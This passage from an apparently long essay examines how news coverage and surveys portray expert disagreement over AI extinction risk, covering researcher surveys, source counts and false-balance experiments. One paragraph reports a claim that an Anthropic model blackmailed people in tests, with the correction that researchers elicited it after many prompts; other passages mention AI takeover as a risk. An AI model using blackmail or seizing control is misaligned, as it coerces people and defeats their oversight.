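Field's way of finding respondents makes it harder to tell whether learning the vocabulary of AI safety makes people more concerned about the risk or whether concerned people are more likely to learn it. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, the program in which Field carried out the study. People usually apply to a safety fellowship because they already think the risk is serious, and they learn the vocabulary once there. The safety researchers were only about 9 percent of the respondents, or ten people at most, but they were far from the average in both concern and familiarity with the vocabulary, and a few such people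 can produce much of a weak correlation between the two.

The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was indeed weak, at −0.23. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Only about 25 people knew the term "scalable oversight" well, so the more dramatic-looking result of 15 percent for that term represents about four people.

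A small experiment in the same survey tested the first explanation more directly. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI misuse that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

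If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, one might expect a good explanation to change more minds. However, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text. The experiment is evidence against the idea that skeptics need only hear the argument once, but five minutes of reading shows little about what years of study would do. In AI Impacts' much larger survey, people who had thought a great deal about the subject answered much like everyone else, which suggests that familiarity makes a modest difference at most.

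Field also found that the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. The worried can therefore accuse the skeptics of not knowing about safety, and the skeptics can accuse the worried of not knowing the technology. Neither accusation works well against the laureates. All three know machine learning as well as anyone, and they have argued about safety for years without converging, so more knowledge would probably not bring the rest of the field to agreement either.

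### What safety leaders believe

If knowing the dangers of AI makes someone an expert, the obvious people to ask are those who work on them full time. In February 2026, ahead of a summit for their field, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Nine put the chance at 70 percent or higher.

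The lowest answer any safety leader in the group gave was 5 percent, the same as the median answer in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers.

Much of this striking difference must come from selection. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand will probably choose a different career, and is unlikely to be invited to a summit on existential risk. The organizers warned that respondents had probably already concluded that the risks deserved special attention. The 25 percent is a useful measure of what committed people in this field believe, but it can't show that studying AI safety would lead an ordinary researcher to the same number.

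Selection may also affect surveys of people who build AI, in the opposite direction. A student who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to help build it, and researchers who come to that view may leave the field. Selection could therefore make AI Impacts' median of 5 percent too low, just as it could make the safety leaders' 25 percent too high. Every group of people who understand AI well includes some whose opinion of it influenced their choice of work.

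The safety leaders don't agree closely with each other or with Hinton either. The middle half of their estimates ran from 14 to 50 percent. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10 percent and was mainly thinking of humans losing power. When asked where their community should direct its resources, 73 percent wanted to do more about people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, they leaned slightly toward doing less about AI systems that take over on their own, the danger Hinton most often describes. Some may have meant only that the risk of people seizing power was more neglected.

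### Are the people closest to AI the least certain?

Another way to choose experts is by how closely they work with the technology. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1998) proposed that uncertainty is lowest among people one step away from the technical knowledge, who use or promote the results without producing them. The people who produce the knowledge are often quite uncertain about it, because they have seen how it goes wrong. Uncertainty is also higher among outsiders, so a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle, which gives the trough its name. MacKenzie was questioning the common assumption that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that people who know nothing about it are afraid.

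O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports this idea, and write that there is "more uncertainty among the researchers who are closest" to AI. Their evidence for this is thin. They show that researchers have many different worries, but each researcher could still be completely certain of their own view. They also did not measure how closely each respondent worked with the most advanced systems, and most respondents worked at universities or research organizations rather than at the companies that build those systems.

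MacKenzie's idea that people one step away from a technology tend to be too sure of themselves is still a useful caution about the laureates. Hinton left Google in 2023, and LeCun is developing a different kind of AI from the language models behind today's agents, so both may now be one step away from the newest systems. The idea fits LeCun's "zero concerns" better than it fits Hinton, who keeps repeating that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. LeCun could reply that he is very close to the technology that will matter in the end, and that language models are the distraction.

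Being close to the technology has disadvantages too. Engineers can become attached to what they build, and their salaries may depend on its success. Even if the people closest to AI are the least certain, they are not necessarily the most afraid. As they become less certain, a researcher who had been sure that AI was harmless might raise her estimate of the chance of disaster from 0 to 5 percent, while a colleague who had been sure of disaster might lower his to 5 percent.

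## Whom does AI news quote, and which side gets more room?

Several research teams have counted whom journalists quote about AI, or which dangers they write about, across hundreds or thousands of articles. People from technology companies tend to be the largest group of sources, or to tie with academics. Existential risk comes up in only about 7 percent of the articles that mention any harm from AI. But nobody seems to have counted how many of the people quoted on existential risk warned of it and how many dismissed it.

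### The same few names in Canada

Canadian reporters relied on Hinton and Bengio long before either man became famous for his warnings. *Entraîner l'actualité*, a French-language report by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, examined AI coverage in Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021. The researchers used software to pick out people's names and sort articles by topic, and they interviewed 14 journalists. Three of them summarized the results in English in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), which reports that Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, were named more often. Hinton was more common in English-language papers and Bengio in French ones.

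In those years Hinton and Bengio appeared as enthusiasts, and Dandurand and colleagues write that the two men used interviews to argue for developing and adopting AI. Newspapers mentioned the physicist Stephen Hawking more than any other critic, but his 71 mentions were only about a seventh of Bengio's total. Social scientists hardly appeared. Because reporters had been calling Hinton and Bengio for a decade, the two already had their attention when they began to warn about extinction in 2023.

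The journalists gave practical reasons for their choice of sources. One told Dandurand and colleagues that nobody was better placed to talk about AI than the people building it. That makes sense for questions about how a neural network works, but much less for questions about what AI will do to society. Nearly 45 percent of the French-language articles ran in the business pages, where reporters naturally call people who build and sell things.

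These figures count names rather than quotations, so they can include stories that mention Bengio without quoting him. Canada is also an unusual case because Hinton and Bengio were national celebrities there and the government had committed more than $1 billion to AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues discussed below, reports the Canadian team's explanation that the press avoided controversy partly because the country was promoting its AI industry as a national project.

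German newspapers and magazines quoted a much wider range of people. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues examined articles about text-generating AI in ten of these publications from November 2022 to April 2024. They found 1,247 cases of a person being quoted on the subject. Musk accounted for 33 and Sam Altman of OpenAI for 32, together about 5 percent. Of the people quoted, 17 percent appeared in more than one article. Stories about extinction may still be more likely to feature a celebrity than stories about chatbots in schools.

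### How much comes from industry?

In 2018 researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, analyzed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets and titled their study *An Industry-Led Debate*. Nielsen, who was the institute's director when he wrote *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports there that nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia.

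*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found a much higher figure for the New York Times. In a sample of articles from January to March 2024, 67 percent of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies.

| Coverage | What the researchers counted | From companies | From academia or science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six British outlets, eight months of 2018 | Different sources | 33% | About 17% |
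| Ten German newspapers and magazines, November 2022 to April 2024 | Speakers quoted on text-generating AI | 30% | 30% |
| New York Times, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Some part of the other 33% |

The three teams studied different countries and kinds of article, so the table does not show that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024. Barakat's sample included business news, such as a lawsuit by the social network X, in which company people would be hard to avoid.

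A large share of industry sources also doesn't show which side got more room, because people in industry disagreed about the risk. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, while LeCun, who worked at Meta, dismissed the danger. The categories are also fragile, since a researcher who relies on the job title printed in the newspaper would count the same opinion from LeCun as industry in one story and academia in the next.

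Barakat's observations about labels may be more relevant to the NYU skeptics. The New York Times tended to call company insiders "AI experts", but in one article it called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". It typically presented people from outside the industry as skeptics or contrarians, whatever they claimed. If other newspapers do the same, some professors may look like skeptics partly because reporters cast professors in that role.

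Lüders and colleagues also classified speakers by expertise. Of the 730 with some relevant expertise, about 41 percent had practical skill in developing AI, and 25 percent offered ethical judgment. Only about 20 percent explained how the technology works and where it fails. These categories are rough, since the test coders did not always agree on them, and the ethical group included the novelist John Grisham. But they suggest that the coverage offered little of the independent technical assessment readers would need to weigh Hinton against LeCun.

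### How often does existential risk come up?

The largest count is in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list every negative effect of AI that each article mentioned and sort the effects into categories. They found at least one negative effect in 16,312 articles, and one article could fall into several categories.

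| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs or election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy or discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

That makes roughly 1,180 articles on existential risk, or just under 3 percent of all the AI articles in the sample.

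The 7 percent figure is approximate. GPT-4o put about 15 percent of the test items into a plainly wrong category when the team checked it against human coders. Paywalls and missing pages kept the team from reading about three-quarters of the articles it had found, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented. The figure is also an average over almost three years, including most of a year before ChatGPT, so the share must have been higher around the time of the extinction statement. The sample ends almost two years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, so it doesn't include the coverage that followed.

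In addition, the category covers a topic, not an opinion. A story in which LeCun ridicules fears of extinction still mentions extinction, so the model could easily have counted it along with a story in which Hinton expresses those fears.

Existential risk was somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent). A second study by the same three researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), covered six countries and found that the two sides also meant different things by unsafe AI. American outlets on the right wrote about systems that might wipe out humankind, while those on the left wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails. Both topics fall under the category "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which appeared in 20 percent of the American articles on harm, so that figure greatly overstates the share of stories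 about an AI takeover.

Opinion pages may give long-term dangers more room than news pages do. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers, the latest from October 2023. Eleven argued mainly about long-term or existential risk, 31 about short-term risk and 32 about neither. Computer scientists made 15 contributions, none about long-term risk. The pieces on long-term risk came mostly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and one mathematician wrote four of them. The people who warn of extinction in newspapers are therefore not always the ones who build AI, though with so few articles, two or three more by a worried computer scientist would have changed this pattern.

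*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, found 196 relevant articles in 33 newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's release. Most mentioned existential risk only in passing. Horváthová analyzed five articles closely. These tended to quote an influential person on the danger, often Musk, Altman or Hinton, and then move on to another subject. Every source in the five was a man. Five articles are too few to show how common this pattern is, and Horváthová admits to having opposed the focus on distant dangers from the start.

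### Too much alarm, or too little?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that news outlets flooded the public with doomsday scenarios in 2023. Weiss-Blatt adds that reporters rarely mentioned that much of the alarm came from two overlapping movements, effective altruism and rationalism, whose wealthy donors had funded hundreds of organizations concerned with AI risk. The University College London team that produced the 3 percent figure also thought that public debate gave too narrow a picture of researchers' concerns.

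Whether the news gives existential risk too much room, as critics say, depends on which survey of researchers it is compared with. Existential risk came up in about 7 percent of articles on harm, and about 3 percent of researchers in the London survey named it as their main worry, so by that measure the news slightly overrepresents it. But in AI Impacts' survey, more than a third of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, which makes 7 percent of articles look rather low.

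Headlines give Weiss-Blatt stronger support. Horváthová cites Roe and Perkins's analysis of British headlines from the first five months of 2023, in which 37 percent warned of "impending danger". Only 13 percent were about positive uses of AI, according to Freethink. A warning of danger doesn't necessarily mean extinction, but anyone who only skimmed the headlines that spring would have been more frightened than the topic counts suggest. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) also found that coverage became more cautious, and even alarmist, after ChatGPT's release.

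Counting articles also ignores how many people read each one. Weiss-Blatt reports that a Guardian writer said an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Suppose that every article on existential risk drew five times as many readers as other articles on harm. The 7 percent of articles would then account for

(7 × 5) ÷ (7 × 5 + 93) = 27 percent

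of the reading. One pair of articles is nowhere near enough to establish that ratio, but the example shows how a fairly rare subject could seem to be everywhere.

People who worry about AI made the opposite complaint. LeCun had called it a "simple fact" that people terrified of human-level AI are rarely the ones who build AI models. jai, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that LeCun was misrepresenting his field, where concern was considerable and growing. The reply was fair, but it relied on the same kind of evidence as LeCun's claim. It quoted Hinton, Bengio and the leading AI companies or their chiefs, and gave no figure for researchers in general.

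If jai is right, dismissals of the risk should make up a larger share of quotations than dismissive researchers do of the field. None of the counts tests this, because none records what the speakers thought about extinction. The eight 2023 stories described earlier offer only limited evidence. Excluding Lambert's long profile of Hinton, they quote about 610 words from Hinton and Bengio combined and about 360 from LeCun. Weiss-Blatt could cite them because the warnings got more room, and jai could cite them because LeCun got more than the average for the other two and quite possibly more than his view's share of opinion in the field.

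Both complaints could also be true, since newspapers could run too many stories about extinction and, in those stories, make outright dismissal of the risk look more common among researchers than it is.

Neither complaint about extinction fits the decade before ChatGPT very well, because critics of every kind struggled to get coverage. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies in which coverage was mostly positive and focused on economics. More recent work suggests this has changed. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester paper, describes coverage in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 as more critical than people had assumed.

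### The critics who fit neither side

Some researchers think AI is dangerous and wish reporters would talk less about extinction. The best known is Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. When the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in AI development, Gebru and several colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, published a reply. They wanted attention to go to harms that were already happening, such as biased systems and the spread of false information.

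They argue, in part, that these harms have identifiable victims. In one example from the American coverage, police wrongly arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant because facial recognition software had matched her to a carjacking suspect. This harm can be established without a forecast, and a government could regulate such software now.

They also suspect the companies' motives. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who co-wrote the reply with Gebru, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster "to distract everyone from their practices", according to *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review. In this view, talk of extinction makes a company look powerful and responsible while it keeps using other people's data and polluting the internet with false text.

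The suspicion is harder to apply to Hinton, who left his company before giving most of his warnings. The counts also don't support the idea that extinction crowded present harms out of the news. In Allaham and colleagues' sample, societal harms came up about seven times as often as extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues add that AI coverage grew so much after November 2022 that almost every AI topic got more space, so stories about extinction could multiply without displacing stories about discrimination. Distraction may still have happened in parliaments or on front pages, which these studies did not measure.

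News stories may have covered the critics' subjects without including the critics. A reporter can write about job losses, for example, and quote only executives. In Barakat's sample, people from civil society organizations made up just 3.5 percent of those mentioned.

People can be concerned about both the present and the future. The journalist Karen Hao told Weiss-Blatt that long-term worries grow out of short-term ones, which will get worse if nobody deals with them. John Mecklin, who edits the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, has argued for covering existential threats first, because no other issue will matter if civilization does not survive. Gebru's side can answer that this argument applies only to real threats, and the experts Mecklin consults disagree about whether superintelligence will ever exist.

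A story that quotes one worried scientist and one unworried scientist has no obvious place for Gebru, who would probably want much tighter control of companies like the one LeCun worked for. If a reporter leaves her out, readers don't see the view that AI needs strict regulation for reasons unrelated to a takeover. Grouping her with LeCun, as the BBC did with similar critics in 2023, makes the unworried camp look larger than it is.

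### The count that would settle it

None of these studies appears to report how often journalists quoted LeCun, how they identified him, or how many skeptics came from NYU. Researchers could find out without much difficulty by taking the roughly 1,180 articles on existential risk that Allaham and colleagues identified, adding some paywalled articles and some from 2025 and 2026, and drawing 400 at random. That sample would be enough to estimate most shares to within about 5 percentage points.

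Two coders working separately would record each quoted person's name, the job given in the article, any other relevant job the article left out, and the number of words quoted. They would also record whether the person warned of existential risk, dismissed it, said that present harms mattered more, or expressed uncertainty. With only two categories, they would have to group Gebru with LeCun and assign Kyunghyun Cho to a side when he declined to pick one. Lüders and colleagues recorded names and institutions for their German speakers, so part of this work may already be done for one country.

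The NYU figure would also need a baseline. If a tenth of the academics who dismissed the risk worked at NYU, that could be because NYU is a large university with a strong AI faculty in a city full of reporters. The researchers would have to check what share of authors at the main AI conferences work at NYU. They would also have to count the NYU professors who gave warnings, since reporters may have called NYU often, whatever its professors thought.

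## Was this false balance, and what does it do to readers?

False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported among experts when they are not. American newspapers did this when they covered climate change in the 1990s. It is less clear that coverage of AI risk did, because no survey has found AI researchers close to agreement on how dangerous AI is. The coverage is more open to the narrower criticism that it gave readers the wrong idea of what the disagreement looks like.

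### The climate case

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) is the standard study of false balance. It covered news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the Washington Post and the New York Times. A search found 3,543 stories. The study analyzed a sample of 636, and 340 of those dealt with whether people were causing the warming.

| How the story treated the cause of warming | Share of 340 stories |
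|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and purely natural ones | 53% |
| Both views, with more emphasis on human causes | 35% |
| Both views, with more emphasis on doubt | 6% |
| Only the case for human causes | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff compared the stories with reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had concluded that people were contributing to the warming. They thought the second row came closest to the science, so they accepted some coverage of skeptics. But they objected to stories like a 1995 Washington Post article that quoted an astrophysicist's prediction that the theory of man-made warming would soon look like "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century".

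In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasized the human causes of climate change. Equal treatment became the norm in 1990, so newspapers began to show scientists as evenly split just as the IPCC's first report put their agreement in writing. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to politics and to a small group of skeptics whom reporters kept quoting. Few reporters have the time or training to check a scientific claim, and quoting someone who disagrees with it is a quick substitute.

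The study also examined 367 stories about what to do about warming. Of these, 78 percent gave similar attention to cautious, voluntary measures and to urgent, compulsory ones, which Boykoff and Boykoff also called bias. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, accepted that newspapers had misreported the science but objected that the study had confused scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection is fair, because temperature measurements can't determine how much a country should pay to avoid future warming. Likewise, even if all AI researchers agreed on the size of the risk, they could disagree about whether to slow down.

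### Does AI coverage meet the two conditions?

Koehler (2016) writes in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* that about 97 percent of scientific reports on climate change support the view that people are causing it. Opinion on AI risk is much more divided. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of the worst outcome at 10 percent or more. A newspaper that treated either Hinton's fear or LeCun's confidence as the settled view of the field would make a worse mistake than one that quoted both.

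Experts come closer to consensus on some narrower questions. About three-quarters of the members who answered the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current methods would produce human-level AI. A story that gave equal space to someone who was sure it would might show mild false balance. Even then, the comparison with climate is loose. The IPCC assessed measurements of something that was already happening, while AI researchers are guessing about machines that do not exist yet, and would still be guessing if 97 percent of them agreed.

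The second condition is also hard to apply. Some stories made the field look evenly split, and AI Impacts did find a roughly even split on whether the risk is at least 10 percent. A reporter could therefore have got the proportions about right by accident.

The stories were less accurate about the kind of disagreement. They suggested two camps, one terrified and one unconcerned. In AI Impacts' question about long-run outcomes, the median answer was 5 percent, so at least half of the respondents answered 5 percent or more. Only 38 percent answered 10 percent or more. That leaves

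50 − 38 = 12 percent

as the smallest possible share who gave an answer from 5 percent up to just under 10. These people think disaster is unlikely but far from negligible, and neither Hinton nor LeCun speaks for them.

This is a less serious fault than the one in the climate stories, because nobody was casting doubt on an established fact. It could still affect what readers want from their governments. Readers who think the experts are bitterly divided may want to wait until the dispute is settled, but if they knew that a typical researcher sees a small chance of catastrophe, they might want safety research funded now, whichever side is right.

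### The dispute over *The AI Doc*

Critics of AI coverage have also made the opposite charge, that journalists treat alarm as more respectable than it is. In April 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt made this charge against the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, released in theaters on March 27. In the film, co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks prominent people in AI whether this is a good time to have a child.

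In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt argued that it was not balance to put Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. The review's list of interviewees includes seven people whom Weiss-Blatt considers alarmists or populists, five people who speak on AI ethics (among them Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender), two enthusiasts, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of the three laureates is on the list.

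Weiss-Blatt makes a reasonable case that the film is slanted. It opens with the most frightening predictions and ends with a call to action from Tristan Harris, a campaigner whom it presents as between the two camps. According to the review, Harris's organization had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. Viewers should know about this funding, just as readers should know that LeCun worked at Meta.

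However, a film can be slanted without creating false balance. Whether it does depends on what experts think, and Weiss-Blatt cites no survey of them. The charge of false balance would be strong if nearly all AI researchers put the chance of extinction close to zero. But AI Impacts' results show that concern is common among people who publish AI research, including many who have never campaigned about anything.

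The same results support Weiss-Blatt about the most extreme guests. The mean answer to AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment was 16.2 percent. Even if everyone else had answered zero, the share of respondents who answered 90 percent or more could not have been above

16.2 ÷ 90 = 18 percent

The true share must be smaller, since many of the others gave answers well above zero. People who are nearly certain of doom are therefore a minority, and a film that lets several of them set the tone makes their view look more common than it is. Measuring how much more would require timing each speaker, recording how likely that speaker thinks disaster is, and comparing the result with a survey.

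Weiss-Blatt also accuses the film of leaving false claims unchallenged. In one scene, an interviewee tells Roher that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail people "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers had tried hundreds of prompts before they got that behavior. This correction is useful, and it also applies to Hinton, who has cited such tests as an early sign of danger. But a film can get facts wrong without misrepresenting how experts are divided, so this complaint needs separate evidence from the first.

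### What do readers conclude from a quotation on each side?

Some of the clearest experiments on false balance are about vaccines. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly gave 327 people one of four articles. One presented claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, two presented only one side, and the fourth was about something else. Scientists have found no such link, but readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. Their belief that experts were divided seemed to explain their lower certainty.

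The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates in the autumn of 2011, using real news articles. The 80 students who read a balanced article were less certain that vaccines were safe (Dixon and Clarke, 2012, *Effect of falsely balanced media coverage of the autism-vaccine controversy*) and less likely to plan to vaccinate their future children (*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy*, 2013).

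These readers didn't know how many experts took each side, so it was natural for them to rely on the article. Koehler tested whether the effect would disappear if people knew the exact numbers. In the first set of studies, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a good, mixed or bad review, and then estimated the film's overall score. Critics loved five of the films and were divided on the other five. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. Although the counts were enough to estimate the score, people who read the excerpts were worse at telling the loved films from the divisive ones than people who saw only the counts.

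Psychologists often express the size of such an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Koehler found a *d* of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 in three versions of the study. At 0.29, about 61 percent of the people who saw only the counts would do better than the average person who also read the excerpts, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The largest effect came from the version in which participants had to read each excerpt in order to rate it, which suggests that the harm grows when people pay more attention to the excerpts.

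In that version, Koehler also asked participants how much the critics had agreed in general. Everyone had the same counts, but the average rating was 2.5 among people who had read the best and worst reviews, 3.6 among those who had seen only the counts, and 4.5 among those who had read two typical reviews. Each increase was about one standard deviation. Hinton and LeCun are much like the best and worst reviews, so pairing them probably makes researchers seem further apart than they are. Quoting two researchers who both say 5 percent would also mislead readers, by making the field look united.

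In a second study, Koehler used statements that a panel of leading economists had responded to. Each of the 393 participants saw one statement with the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain, and about half also read a comment from each side. For comparison, the last row of the table shows how language researchers answered a question about AI in the 2022 survey run largely from NYU.

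| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times helps consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical wages stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |
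| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | Not offered | 64% |

The paired comments made the economists seem much less united on the first two statements, but made little difference on the next two, where the economists were divided. This difference between the two kinds of question explained about 3 percent of the variation in participants' answers that other factors did not explain. The effect is small, but participants were shown the correct percentages, unlike readers of the laureate stories.

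AI risk is more like the minimum wage than the carbon tax, so Koehler's second study suggests that quoting Hinton against LeCun does little to mislead readers about whether researchers are divided, because they are. The vaccine experiments carry over even less directly, since they were about a claim that scientists had already tested and rejected. The film studies are more relevant because they show how extreme quotations can exaggerate a disagreement. But these are inferences from research on films and economics. None of these researchers gave people a story about the laureates and asked what share of AI researchers agreed with each man.

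### Do readers notice two against one?

A reporter who quotes two worried laureates and one calm one might hope readers will at least learn that the worried side is larger. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch tested something similar in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020), with 887 participants, most of them German students. Participants watched a mock television debate about a vaccine against an invented disease. In some versions three scientific advocates faced three vaccine deniers, and in others five advocates faced one denier.

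The debate made participants less willing to be vaccinated, and the five-to-one version was no better at preventing this than the even one. About four-fifths of those asked remembered exactly how many people were on each side, so they had noticed the numbers but did not seem to give them much weight. Schmid and colleagues mention another experiment in which four statements against one did increase people's confidence in the majority, so the question is not settled.

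A short warning about false balance before the debate worked better. In both experiments that included it, the warning slightly reduced the debate's damage to people's intention to be vaccinated. Schmid and colleagues measured attitudes toward a vaccine, not estimates of expert opinion. Still, if a five-to-one majority hardly moves an audience, a two-to-one majority can't be relied on to inform it.

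### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 Nature editorial, recounts that Nature's editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called such fearmongering "not constructive". Gebru and Bender make a similar complaint. If these critics are right, stories about the laureates could harm readers even if they describe the experts accurately.

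In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts, all on one topic: existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

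The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Only one result pointed clearly toward distraction. In the second experiment, people's ratings of how serious present harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

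These results are directly about AI and come from a large sample, and they make it unlikely that a few frightening headlines cause readers to forget about bias or lost jobs. But people filling in a rating scale can say they are very concerned about everything at once, while a parliament with time for one AI bill, or an editor with room for one AI story, has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did not study those choices, so their title is a little too broad. They also didn't ask people how much experts agree.

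A much smaller survey measured opinions before and after a longer and more personal warning. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard that superintelligent AI would likely kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered the same questions before and afterward. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest did not change theirs.

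People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. This suggests that people who know least about AI risk are most affected by whichever expert they hear. But it is weak evidence about news readers, because the audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, there was no comparison group, and people answered minutes after listening to one of the survey's two authors. At the Munk Debate, where two skeptics argued the other side, the audience had moved slightly toward them.

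### Could reporters use something better than famous names?

One remedy for false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which reporters describe a dispute and say how many experts, or how much evidence, each side has. Koehler quotes the communication researcher Sharon Dunwoody, who wanted reporters to "find out where the bulk of evidence and expert thought lies" and tell their audiences, while still quoting people who disagree. The BBC's governing body adopted much the same principle in 2014. Nine years later, the BBC printed LeCun's claim that most AI researchers were face-palming, but gave no figure to check it against.

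According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, people in a study of climate reporting gave less weight to deniers after reading a statement that emphasized the scientific consensus. Reporters covering AI risk have no consensus to state, so they would have to report the spread of expert opinion instead. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, give some reason to think readers can cope with that. They reviewed 48 publications and found that giving uncertainty as a range or a probability had either a good effect or none, while describing scientists as in conflict never made people trust or believe the science more and often had the opposite effect.

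The finding is encouraging but does not quite fit AI. The ranges in those studies mostly showed how precise an estimate was, such as a sea-level rise of 7 to 15 centimeters. A numerical range of researchers' opinions about extinction still describes conflict between them. Reporters would also have to pick the right survey, since AI Impacts' 5 percent and University College London's 3 percent are answers to different questions.

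Forecasting panels, such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute, are another option. The organizers ask a group of people for the probability of precisely defined events by a certain date. They can later score each forecast, often with a simple penalty:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

Forecasts can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event did not happen, a person who gave it a 10 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.01, and one who gave it 60 percent gets 0.36. Readers can learn whose forecasts deserve attention from these penalties over many questions, but not from a Turing Award.

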